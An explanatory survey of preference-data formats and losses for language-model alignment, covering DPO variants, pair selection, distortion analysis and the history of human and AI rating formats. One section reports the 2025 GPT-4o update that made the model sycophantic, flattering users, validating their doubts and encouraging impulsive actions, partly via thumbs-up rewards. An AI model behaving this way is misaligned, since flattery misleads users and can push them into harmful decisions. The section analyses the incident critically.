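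A single-best choice counts B as a loser, although B may be nearly as good as A. Later in training, B is pushed down harder than the response with the false claim about frost, because B scores higher. A ranking corrects this by giving B credit for beating C and D.

The pushes in each row sum to zero because adding the same amount to every h leaves the loss unchanged. Training can therefore lower the loss while making all four responses less probable, as long as A falls the least. List versions of DPO also rely on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so near-duplicate responses distort them as they distort a reward model.

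### Ranked Choice Preference Optimization

*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) generalizes this substitution into a method called Ranked Choice Preference Optimization. The method works with any choice model whose probabilities depend only on the rewards and whose likelihood is practical to compute. Tang and Feng try it with two models, the logit model and Mallows-RMJ.

Mallows-RMJ uses only the order of the rewards. Each step down the order multiplies an option's chance of winning by a factor φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, four options win 53%, 27%, 13% and 7% of the time. With two options, the better one wins 67% of the time, however much better it is.

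A likelihood that depends only on order gives no gradient, so Tang and Feng replace its sharp steps with a logistic curve. The loss for a pair becomes

−ln φ × σ(h(rejected) − h(preferred))

One method estimates how uncertain the model is about its next words on each prompt, and gives more weight to prompts on which the model is more certain.

If the policy strongly favours the rejected response, DPO gives the pair almost full weight, while the Mallows loss gives it very little and weights close pairs most. Mislabelled pairs therefore do less damage under the Mallows loss, but real errors in the policy are slower to correct. When raters split 70 to 30, DPO's average loss is smallest at a gap of 0.85. The average Mallows loss is proportional to 0.7 − 0.4σ(gap), which keeps falling as the gap grows, so it pushes the policy towards the majority's choice without limit. The Mallows loss also doesn't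 solve the problem of near-duplicates. If 30% of raters pick A1, 30% pick its near-copy A2 and 40% pick B, it still puts B first.

Tang and Feng sampled five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. They used a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, instead of human annotators to score all five, then reduced the resulting rankings to the format they wanted. For the pairwise runs, they kept the best and worst responses. Their "top-2" format records the best and second-best responses and leaves the other three unordered.

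The judge was also a model, GPT-4.1-mini. It compared the trained policies' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table shows win rates for policies trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The length-controlled rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Data | Loss | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
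| None (starting model) | – | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23.6% |
| Best and worst | DPO | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Best and worst | SimPO | 38.8% | 44.2% | 33.5% |
| Best and worst | Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of five | Logit | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
| Best of five | Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Top 2 of five | Logit | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Top 2 of five | Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

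SimPO is a variant of DPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length and drops the starting model from the loss. The paper reports that its best method beats the strongest rival by 19.5 points on AlpacaEval, but that rival is IPO, a weaker method, because DPO and SimPO are counted as special cases of the general recipe. The lead over DPO is 12.8 points, and only 0.7 after adjusting for length, so much of the gain probably comes from longer answers.

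### What produced the gain

The results in the table roughly separate the effect of the choice model from that of the extra responses. Changing only the choice model, from DPO's logit model to Mallows on the same pairs, adds 8.5 points on AlpacaEval before the length adjustment. Keeping the logit model and including the three middle responses adds 7.8. Making both changes adds 10.9, so the two gains overlap. Asking for the second-best response as well as the best adds 1.8 points with Mallows and subtracts 0.4 with the logit model, but neither difference is large relative to standard errors of about 1.7 points. Tang and Feng conclude that top-2 answers generally train better policies than single-best ones, but for this model that holds only with Mallows.

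Their Mallows formula helps explain why naming extra places matters so little. It compares the best response with the second-best, the second-best with the third and so on, with the greatest weight at the top. The last place named is compared with every response below it. When training starts, the upward and downward pushes on a middle response almost cancel. With five options, the winner is pushed up four times as hard as each of the others is pushed down, however many places are named. The second-best response is therefore treated the same as the worst at first, and naming it has an effect only after gaps have opened between the responses. In the experiments, naming one, two, three or four places gave AlpacaEval scores of 51.2%, 53.0%, 52.6% and 51.1%.

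Splitting the top-2 answers into pairs did much worse. Each answer implies seven pairs, and DPO trained on all of them scored 38.5% on AlpacaEval and took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 hours for the list losses. Tang and Feng attribute the low score to splitting, but the policy also trained on seven times as many comparisons of the same responses, so the low score may reflect the same overfitting that the InstructGPT team saw when they shuffled their pairs.

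Top-2 Mallows' advantage over DPO also depends on the judge and the model. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard, DPO scored 25.9% and top-2 Mallows 25.8%, while Mallows on plain pairs scored highest at 27.4%. On Gemma-2-9B, top-2 Mallows beat DPO before the length adjustment but lost to it afterwards. On Mistral-7B, it was clearly ahead on AlpacaEval with or without the adjustment, but level with DPO on Arena-Hard.

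These experiments don't measure the benefit of asking a human rater a richer question. The reward model had to score all five responses to find the best and the worst, so the pairwise runs required as much judgement as the others. Tang and Feng suggest that longer rankings may burden annotators and add noise, which is plausible, but these experiments can't test it because a reward model doesn't get tired.

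### Matching a whole distribution

A list loss can also train toward a target share for every response instead of a single winner. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets such targets and trains the policy's predicted shares to match them. The push on each response is β × (target share − predicted share). With targets of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the four explanations, the first pushes are +0.15β, +0.05β, −0.05β and −0.15β, and they shrink to zero as the predicted shares approach the targets. Training on single-best choices from a large group of raters who split in those proportions would have the same average effect.

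The method keeps a separate target for each quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and combines them using weights that change during training. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Model | SimPO | DPO | Mixed list targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.8% | 36.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.2% | 58.4% | 63.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.3% | 60.5% | 61.5% |

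The benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure whether people would prefer the new policy's answers. The gains are also uneven. For Llama 3 8B, they come mainly from a science test and a set of 273 pronoun puzzles, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. The new method differs from DPO in using lists, target shares and several qualities, so the averages can't show how much each change contributed. In what appears to be the same test on the smallest Llama, a fixed target for helpfulness alone reached 45.6%, which suggests that mixing several qualities contributed only a small part of the gain.

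### Keeping only the best and the worst

Most developers who sample several responses still train on pairs. They score the responses with a reward model or an AI judge, keep the highest and the lowest, and discard the rest. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent version in which the judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the best response scored above 6 and at least 2 points more than the worst. They also dropped pairs where one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy wouldn't simply learn to prefer responses of a certain length.

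With this shortcut, the judge has already scored every response, and the developer only decides which results to train on. A wide gap between two scores makes it more likely that the judge ordered the pair correctly. The earlier point that a predictable comparison teaches little concerned which question to put to a rater, so it doesn't apply here.

Training only on first and last places distorts the rewards. If the rankings of the three responses whose rewards have exponentials 4, 2 and 1 follow the Plackett-Luce model, A comes first with C last eight times as often as the reverse, although A beats C only four times as often in a direct comparison. Training on these pairs recovers exponentials of 8, 2.4 and 1. The order is right, but the gaps are too wide, whereas training on adjacent pairs makes them too narrow. In DPO, wider gaps move the policy further from the starting model, much as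 a smaller β would.

Training on the best and worst responses becomes a problem when they come from a large sample. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and kept those two. The trained policies mostly stopped improving or got worse.

To find better pairs, Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses per prompt: those with the highest and lowest scores, and those at the mean and at one and two standard deviations on either side of it. For each of four models, they trained a separate policy on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results usually came from a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean and a rejected one two below. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that pairing gave a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.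 When the rejected response was only one standard deviation below the chosen one, at the high end of the range, the score was 34.6%. Training loss was lowest for the highest-and-lowest pairs, which they interpreted as a sign of overfitting.

Their practical rule is to choose the best of all the samples and reject the worst of five random ones. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only 1.2 below, while the worst of 200 averages 2.7 below. The safest conclusion is that a rejected response should be clearly bad but not an extreme outlier.

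The improvement is also small for the amount of computing. With 400 samples per prompt, the new rule scored 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the same study's best-and-worst run. But earlier work had reported 48.2% for DPO with five samples per prompt, so the new rule scored 0.9 points higher with 80 times as many samples.

Advice still conflicts on how different the two responses should be. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximise the gap while others favour minimal differences, and suggests choosing rejected responses according to how the policy needs to change. The effect of a minimum gap is hard to test because changing the minimum also changes the amount of data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), raising the minimum from one rating point to five cut the number of pairs from 148,764 to 1,815 and changed the mix of sources.

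A developer with a limited labelling budget might choose which pairs to have judged. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats this choice as an experimental design problem for DPO. One rule in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) selects the two responses whose comparison has the most uncertain outcome. Such rules may not be worth the effort, since *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little advantage over random pairs under the same labelling budget.

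### Where the responses come from

The policy can learn from responses written by an older version of itself, by other models or by a stronger "teacher". DPO accepts any of these, but its loss includes only responses that appear in a comparison. According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), training leaves the probability of any other response unchanged, however good it is. That can't be strictly true of a language model, which uses the same parameters for all its responses, but it shows why the data has to include good responses. If raters compare only C and D, DPO can teach the policy to avoid the claim about frost without steering it towards A.

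Mixing sources creates a different risk. If most of the chosen responses come from a teacher and most of the rejected ones from the policy, the policy can learn whatever distinguishes the two sources. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, a large minimum gap shifted the data towards chosen responses from the teacher, which were typically shorter. The trained policies' answers also got shorter as the minimum rose, though the teacher's share explains only part of this.

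### How much average benefit training can lose

The source of the options matters even more when raters disagree. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss as "distortion". They assume that each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response, and divide the highest average benefit any permitted policy could achieve by the average benefit of the trained policy. Distortion is the largest this ratio can be for any population of users, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users could end up with half the benefit that was possible.

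Each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with sensitivity κ, so a user who gets benefit u(x) from response x and u(y) from response y prefers x with probability σ(κ(u(x) − u(y))). Gölz and colleagues suggest a κ of about 4.6, at which users pick a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time.

Some distortion is unavoidable because choices understate strong preferences, as in the Pell Grant example. With this κ, a benefit of 1 moves a user's choice only about four times as far from a coin flip as a benefit of 0.1. If each user answers once, the distortion of any method can reach at least

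(κ/2) × (1 + exp(−κ)) / (1 − exp(−κ))

which is about 2.3 for a κ of 4.6.

Gölz and colleagues compare reward-based training with Nash learning, which does not fit rewards. Nash learning searches the policies within a set distance of the starting model for one that wins, on average, at least half its comparisons against each of the others. Without the distance limit, the result is the maximal lottery, the voting rule proposed in *Jackpot*. In their analysis, DPO gives the same results as reward-based training.

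| Method | No limit on drift | Drift limited |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Reward-based training and DPO | Above 2.3, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with κ |

The figures are for κ = 4.6. The 2.3 for Nash learning is guaranteed for every starting model and every way of sampling pairs.

The bottom right entry comes from a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and those the policy can write. For example, with a κ of 4.6, suppose response c is an excellent answer from a stronger model, and a and b are two answers from the model in training.

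| Users | Benefit from a | Benefit from b | Benefit from c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Now suppose that c makes up 99% of the sampled options and a and b 0.5% each. Almost every informative comparison involves c, which a beats 4.6% of the time and b beats 4.9% of the time. So b gets a higher fitted reward than a, although 70% of users would prefer a in a direct comparison. This does harm when the starting model almost never writes c and the drift limit keeps it that way, because training can then only move probability between a and b. It moves probability to b, and users get a fifth of the benefit that a would have given them.

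If the two options in a pair are not drawn independently, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of reward-based training has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' comparisons and shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their extended model also covers longer lists split into pairs, but not the shortcut of keeping only the best and worst options, where the scores determine which pair is kept.

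These worst cases were built for a proof and don't show how much benefit real training loses. When the compared responses come from the starting model, the distortion of reward-based training under a drift limit is still an open question. Nash learning also needs the win rate of every pair, which developers have to estimate, and practical versions reintroduce some of the same choices. For example, Direct Nash Optimization, the method in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, approximates the Nash objective by training on selected pairs with large gaps.

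### Thumbs-up data in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one of the changes in the update was an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each click rates one response on a two-point scale and comes from a user who chose to click. The user sees no alternative response, so someone who enjoys being agreed with can reward agreement without comparing it to a more candid reply.

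OpenAI said that such feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses and probably amplified the shift. It believed the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. That balance can be sensitive to how the signals are weighted. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one and the thumbs signal scores it 2 points above. If the thumbs signal has 30% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.1 lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, that change in weight multiplies the final odds of flattery by about 20.

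An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither that statement nor the later one identifies the thumbs data as the sole cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have contributed in combination. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

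OpenAI's account doesn't show that pairwise comparisons would have prevented the problem either. Before the release, OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users, and the results looked good. Its usual measures for such tests include side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Raters who compare two answers can also prefer the one that agrees with them. To isolate the effect of the format, OpenAI would have had to train three otherwise identical versions, one with the thumbs signal, one without it, and one with the same amount of pairwise feedback from the same users. Its account reports no such comparison.

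## What developers collect and why pairs remain the default

Thumbs clicks cost a company almost nothing, but when developers pay people to judge responses, they mostly ask for pairwise comparisons, often with a grade. Pairs became the default indirectly. Between 2017 and 2022, overlapping teams of OpenAI researchers and their collaborators used four formats, and they gave clear reasons for only some of the changes.

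### Four formats in five years

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equally good or say that they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out pairs that a contractor couldn't compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

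"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of scores because people found them easier in some domains and the reward model learned as much from them. Contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per query, so a thousand answers took about an hour.

Text takes longer to judge, so in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four options per prompt to get more out of each reading. In their appendix, they also give practical reasons for dropping the ratings they had tried first. Two good labelers could use the scale differently, so the scores needed adjusting. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless labeler could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, because labelers got used to the policy's new outputs.

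Picking the best of four avoided these problems but was still hard. Often all four summaries had faults, and labelers had to decide which fault mattered least. Two labelers chose the same summary of a Reddit post only 46% of the time. The researchers suggested asking people to describe or correct a fault instead, since two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both are faults.

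Many of the same researchers went back to two options in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), where labelers compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers list two changes meant to improve data quality, which were sending out queries in large batches instead of a continuous stream and working more closely with the labelers. They do not list the change in the number of options.

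One possible reason for using fewer options is that labelers now had to write down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the original post, so every extra summary meant more writing. Labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, which is 44% of the possible agreement beyond chance, compared with 28% for Reddit summaries in 2019. The labelers had also received more training, so the format may not explain the increase.

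InstructGPT's developers then moved to rankings of four to nine responses in 2022, to collect comparisons faster.

### Rankings and graded pairs for assistants

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, also collected rankings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a web page where volunteers dragged two or more replies into order. The project already used these rankings for quality control and spam filtering, so training a reward model on them required no extra work from the volunteers.

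Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and the team merged their rankings with a voting rule called ranked pairs. The rule accepts majority preferences one at a time, starting with the strongest, and skips any that would create a cycle. For example, if two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, the merged order is A, B, C. A unanimous vote would give the same order, so the merged ranking doesn't show that the volunteers disagreed about A and B.

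The reinforcement learning results were mixed. One model with 30 billion parameters gained on a chat benchmark but fell from 0.20 to 0.15 on a coding test. Kilcher and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this was partly because people had written the replies, whereas InstructGPT's raters ranked the model's own responses.

Meta used pairs on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports more than a million pairwise comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, raters increasingly answered that one response was only negligibly better or that they were unsure.

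For the next model, annotators held conversations and compared two responses at each turn. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the responses came from different models, partly to make the data more diverse. Annotators rated their preference on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". They could then improve the preferred response by editing it or telling the model what to change. When they did, the result was a ranking of three responses (edited, chosen, rejected), although they had compared only two.

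| Project | Options | Rater's answer | What reward model training used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and games, 2017 | 2 | Winner, tie or "can't compare" | Winners and ties |
| Summaries, 2019 | 4 | Best option | Best option |
| Summaries, 2020 | 2 | Nine-point confidence | Winner |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 4 to 9 | Full ranking | All pairs |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 | 2 or more | Full ranking | Rankings |
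| Llama 3, 2024 | 2 | Four grades, sometimes an edit | Winners of clear pairs, plus edits |

Developers have disagreed about what to do with close calls. Llama 3's developers trained only on the top two grades. Stiennon and colleagues had found that the reward model learned less from low-confidence answers than from confident ones, but that including them was still better than leaving them out. They had more reason to keep every answer, because they had only about 65,000 comparisons, less than a fifteenth of what Meta collected for Llama 2.

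### What recent reports disclose

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes its format in unusual detail. Its developers collected responses from 17 models and, for each prompt, paired responses from two different models. They used the same comparison scale and number of annotators as for HelpSteer2-Preference.

Developers rarely publish such detail. Lambert describes the collection of human preference data as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, no developer of an open model had released all of its human preference data along with the methods used to collect it, and the balance of human and AI judgements used to train the latest models was unknown. Pairs are therefore known to be the default only in published work, and commercial developers may use other formats without saying so.

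The query formats that companies show their users are easier to observe. Lambert reproduces a ChatGPT screen showing two responses from different test versions, with nearly the same content. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) also shows two responses and lets visitors declare a tie. Image generators such as Midjourney show several images at once and train on the user's selection.

### The cost of reading

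Image generators can offer more options because people take in a picture at a glance. Four explanations of autumn leaves take longer to read, but someone ranking them needs to read each one only once. Comparing the same four explanations in separate pairs takes six comparisons and twelve readings.

Responses in Llama 3's preference data averaged 284 tokens (words or parts of words). At 300 tokens a minute, an annotator would spend 3.8 minutes reading four responses to rank them, and 11.4 minutes reading the same responses as six separate pairs.

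A ranking of four equally good responses provides about as much information as 3.8 separate comparisons, or 0.96 for each response read. Separate pairs provide 0.5 for each response read, so a ranking roughly doubles the information gained per response, rather than tripling it as its six pairs would suggest.

This example omits the effort of remembering four texts. Sorting four responses takes up to five decisions, and a rater who forgets a response must reread it. The ranking loses its advantage once the rater has read each response 1.9 times on average. Thinking time matters less, because a rater who never rereads would have to spend about three minutes on each decision, in either format, before pairs had the advantage.

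The rater could instead use the same four readings for two pairs, each from a different prompt. That produces only two comparisons, but a reward model has to work on new prompts, and a second prompt may improve it more than extra comparisons on the first.

Prompt length also matters, because a longer list adds proportionally less reading when the prompt is long. In the 2019 summarization project, posts could be 500 tokens long and summaries at most 75, so most of the reading went into the post. Llama 3's prompts averaged 45 tokens. The table shows how many plain comparisons each format is worth per 1,000 tokens read, counting the prompt once per query and again assuming equally good responses.

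| Task | Pair | Best of four | Ranking of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75-token summaries of a 500-token post | 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 284-token responses to a 45-token prompt | 1.6 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

Best of four made sense for summaries but would be a poor choice for Llama 3's conversations. The Llama 3 figures count only the latest prompt, because Meta's annotators had conducted the conversations themselves and already knew the earlier turns. Someone new to a conversation would have to read far more before the first response, so extra options would add proportionally less reading.

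Reading effort alone doesn't explain the history, however. Stiennon's team moved from four options to two, even though it limited summaries to fewer than 48 tokens, which made extra options less work to read. InstructGPT's developers moved to more options, with longer responses. Rankings also give the best return in both rows of the table, so developers would collect them everywhere if only reading effort mattered.

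Ranking short texts doesn't seem to take much extra time, so the effort of ranking may not be the missing drawback. In the experiment by Ou and colleagues, people who judged several outputs at once took about as long per output as people who compared two. This is only weak evidence about long responses or raters who work all day.

Conversations add work for raters that the table leaves out. When raters judge every turn, the conversation usually continues from the response they chose, so the lower places in a ranking don't affect what happens next. Llama 3's conversations averaged 3.8 turns, and showing four responses at each turn instead of two would have doubled the number of responses to read each time.

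### Software and data that expect pairs

Standard DPO code needs a "chosen" and a "rejected" response for each prompt, and public datasets often come in this form. Tang and Feng say that reducing richer feedback to pairs is convenient for such algorithms but risks losing information.

Convenience matters more when time is short. Lambert describes a typical contract for human preference data as six weeks of weekly deliveries, with a small contract priced at around $500,000. Buyers use the early batches to correct the labelling instructions and often discard much of that data. If the data don't fit the existing training software, the buyer can't tell the supplier in time what to fix, and the data may go stale before anyone uses them. A team that tries a new format has to write the training code and debug the labelling instructions within the same few weeks.

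The 2017 and 2020 projects used pairs well before DPO appeared in 2023, so software can't explain why developers first adopted them. Developers whose software expects pairs can still collect rankings, because a few lines of code can split a ranking into pairs. Large teams can also change their software. To train Llama 3's reward model, Meta's developers put each prompt in a single row of data with its two or three responses in random order, and found that this saved computation without reducing accuracy.

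Developers often collect rich answers and then discard part of them, as would be expected if software were the main obstacle. The 2020 summarization loss used only the winner and ignored the nine-point scale. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early work on Claude likewise reduced an eight-point scale to a winner and a loser.

Llama 3 points to another explanation, that the extra detail in grades may not help enough to justify a special loss. Its developers already had Llama 2's margin loss, which used grades, but they removed the margin because it helped less as the dataset grew. They still used the grades to discard close pairs, which requires no special loss.

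### Fresh responses every round

Lambert says the best preference data come from the current family of models, and that data pooled from other popular models are a weaker substitute. Developers therefore collect data in rounds. Llama 3 had six rounds, each with responses from the latest models. Its reward model was trained on all the data collected so far, while DPO mainly used the newest batches.

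In the 2019 project, labelers judged the policy's new summaries and the researchers continuously retrained the reward model while the policy was still training. A bug in any part could stop the whole process. By the time quality checks identified a poor labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches was a better compromise, and the 2020 project did so.

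Developers need fresh data quickly, but that doesn't obviously favour pairs. They can sample four responses from the latest policy almost as easily as two, and InstructGPT's developers chose rankings because they were faster. The need for fresh data does make large public collections of rankings less valuable, because their responses come from older models or, in OpenAssistant's case, from people.

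Long lists also become harder to rank as models improve. Llama 2's raters reported that two responses from an improved model were often hard to choose between, so a ranking of four may contain several arbitrary decisions. A tie option or a best-worst question would avoid some of them. Llama 3's developers kept using pairs and took the two responses from different models.

### Whether IIA held other formats back

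Xu and colleagues argue that methods whose statistical models assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) hinder new query formats, because a developer who tries a longer list of responses may get a worse policy. Their experiments show this can happen when raters pick only the best of several similar responses.

The 2019 summarization project may have had a problem with near-duplicates that the researchers missed because nobody was looking for it. They thought that data quality was the limiting factor and that continuous collection had made it worse, which could also be true.

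The argument works less well for rankings. Developers can split a ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did in 2022, which avoids the reversal in Xu and colleagues' example without a new statistical model. If IIA had been the main obstacle, this approach should have become common, but most published methods use plain pairs.

IIA also isn't needed to explain why single-best choices are rare in chat. Even if the logit model is exactly right, they yield less information than pairs for the same amount of reading. The IIA explanation is most plausible for short outputs, such as suggested replies or images, where people can pick the best option quickly and near-duplicates are common.

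### AI raters and long lists

An AI rater reads thousands of responses for a small fraction of a human rater's wage, so reading costs should matter much less. Many developers have still given AI raters the same pairwise task. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), developers gave AI judges nearly the same guidelines as their human annotators. They left out the passages about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, the passages about web search. Each request contained up to eight labelled pairs as examples and one new pair to judge. Developers may have kept the pairwise format partly because they can put human answers about pairs straight into the request as examples.

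Instructions for an AI judge can still be more demanding than those for a person. In *Libra* (2025), the judge has to write its own answer to the prompt before it compares the two responses. It then has four options, since it can rate either response "significantly better" or "slightly better" but can't declare a tie.

Judging every pair becomes expensive when there are many responses, even if a model is the judge. *TaP* (2025) collected responses from 65 models to each prompt, which makes 2,080 possible pairs. To reduce this number but keep variety, it grouped similar responses into five clusters and kept one from each, leaving ten pairs. The stated aim was to cut annotation costs, but the clustering should also remove most near-duplicates before anyone judges them.

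Asking for a ranking is another way to avoid collecting many separate pairs. *Are You Sure?* (2024) prompts a model to comment on each response in under 40 words, then rank them all, with ties allowed. In Nectar, a public dataset, an AI rater ranked seven responses to each prompt, and each ranking implies 21 pairs. AI rankings are cheap but not necessarily reliable, since the order in which responses appear can sway AI raters too.

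Reward models choose from the longest lists of responses. After each round of Llama 3's training, the developers typically sampled 10 to 30 responses per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned the model on it. Human raters could not make single-best choices at this scale. Near-duplicates can't split the vote, because the reward model scores each response separately. But the reward model was trained on human comparisons of two or three responses, so any distortion in those comparisons affects its choice.

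### Scores that need no comparison

A rubric, or list of criteria with points for each, lets an AI rater judge one response at a time. Llama 3's developers used a simple rubric to filter coding examples for fine-tuning. An earlier version of the model gave each example one point for correct code and one for good style, and the developers kept only examples with both points. Benchmark performance fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many of the hardest prompts. The developers then revised some of the hard examples until they passed.

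The episode shows a danger of absolute scores, which is that a fixed standard removes more of the difficult material. A comparison still produces a winner when all the answers are imperfect. Scores from different AI raters may also conflict. When Llama 3's developers looked for high-quality examples, the scores from the reward model and a prompted Llama model often differed, and the developers got the best results by keeping any example that either model rated highly.

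Developers sometimes turn separate scores back into pairs by matching a prompt's highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, not necessarily the worst. Lambert describes this practice in UltraFeedback and datasets derived from it.

Programs can supply pairs too. In mathematics, a correct answer becomes the chosen response and an incorrect answer becomes the rejected one. In an example from Lambert, a user wants a poem about a goldfish with every sentence starting with "g". The developer prompts a model once with that condition and once without it, then uses the two poems as the chosen and rejected responses to the full request.

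Pairs are an indirect way to use such a check. If three of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, they form 15 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, but those pairs add no information to the eight marks. If all eight are wrong, there are no such pairs. Reinforcement learning can use each mark directly as a reward, so the developer needs no query format for these tasks.

As AI raters and programs take over the easier judgements, people answer fewer but harder queries. Lambert says that, apart from preference data, developers now mainly pay people to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Reading two long, technical responses carefully may take most of the time available for a query, so it makes more sense to ask for more feedback on those two than to add a third. Raters can mark good and bad passages quickly. A correction takes longer to write, but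 it also gives the developer a response that neither model had produced.
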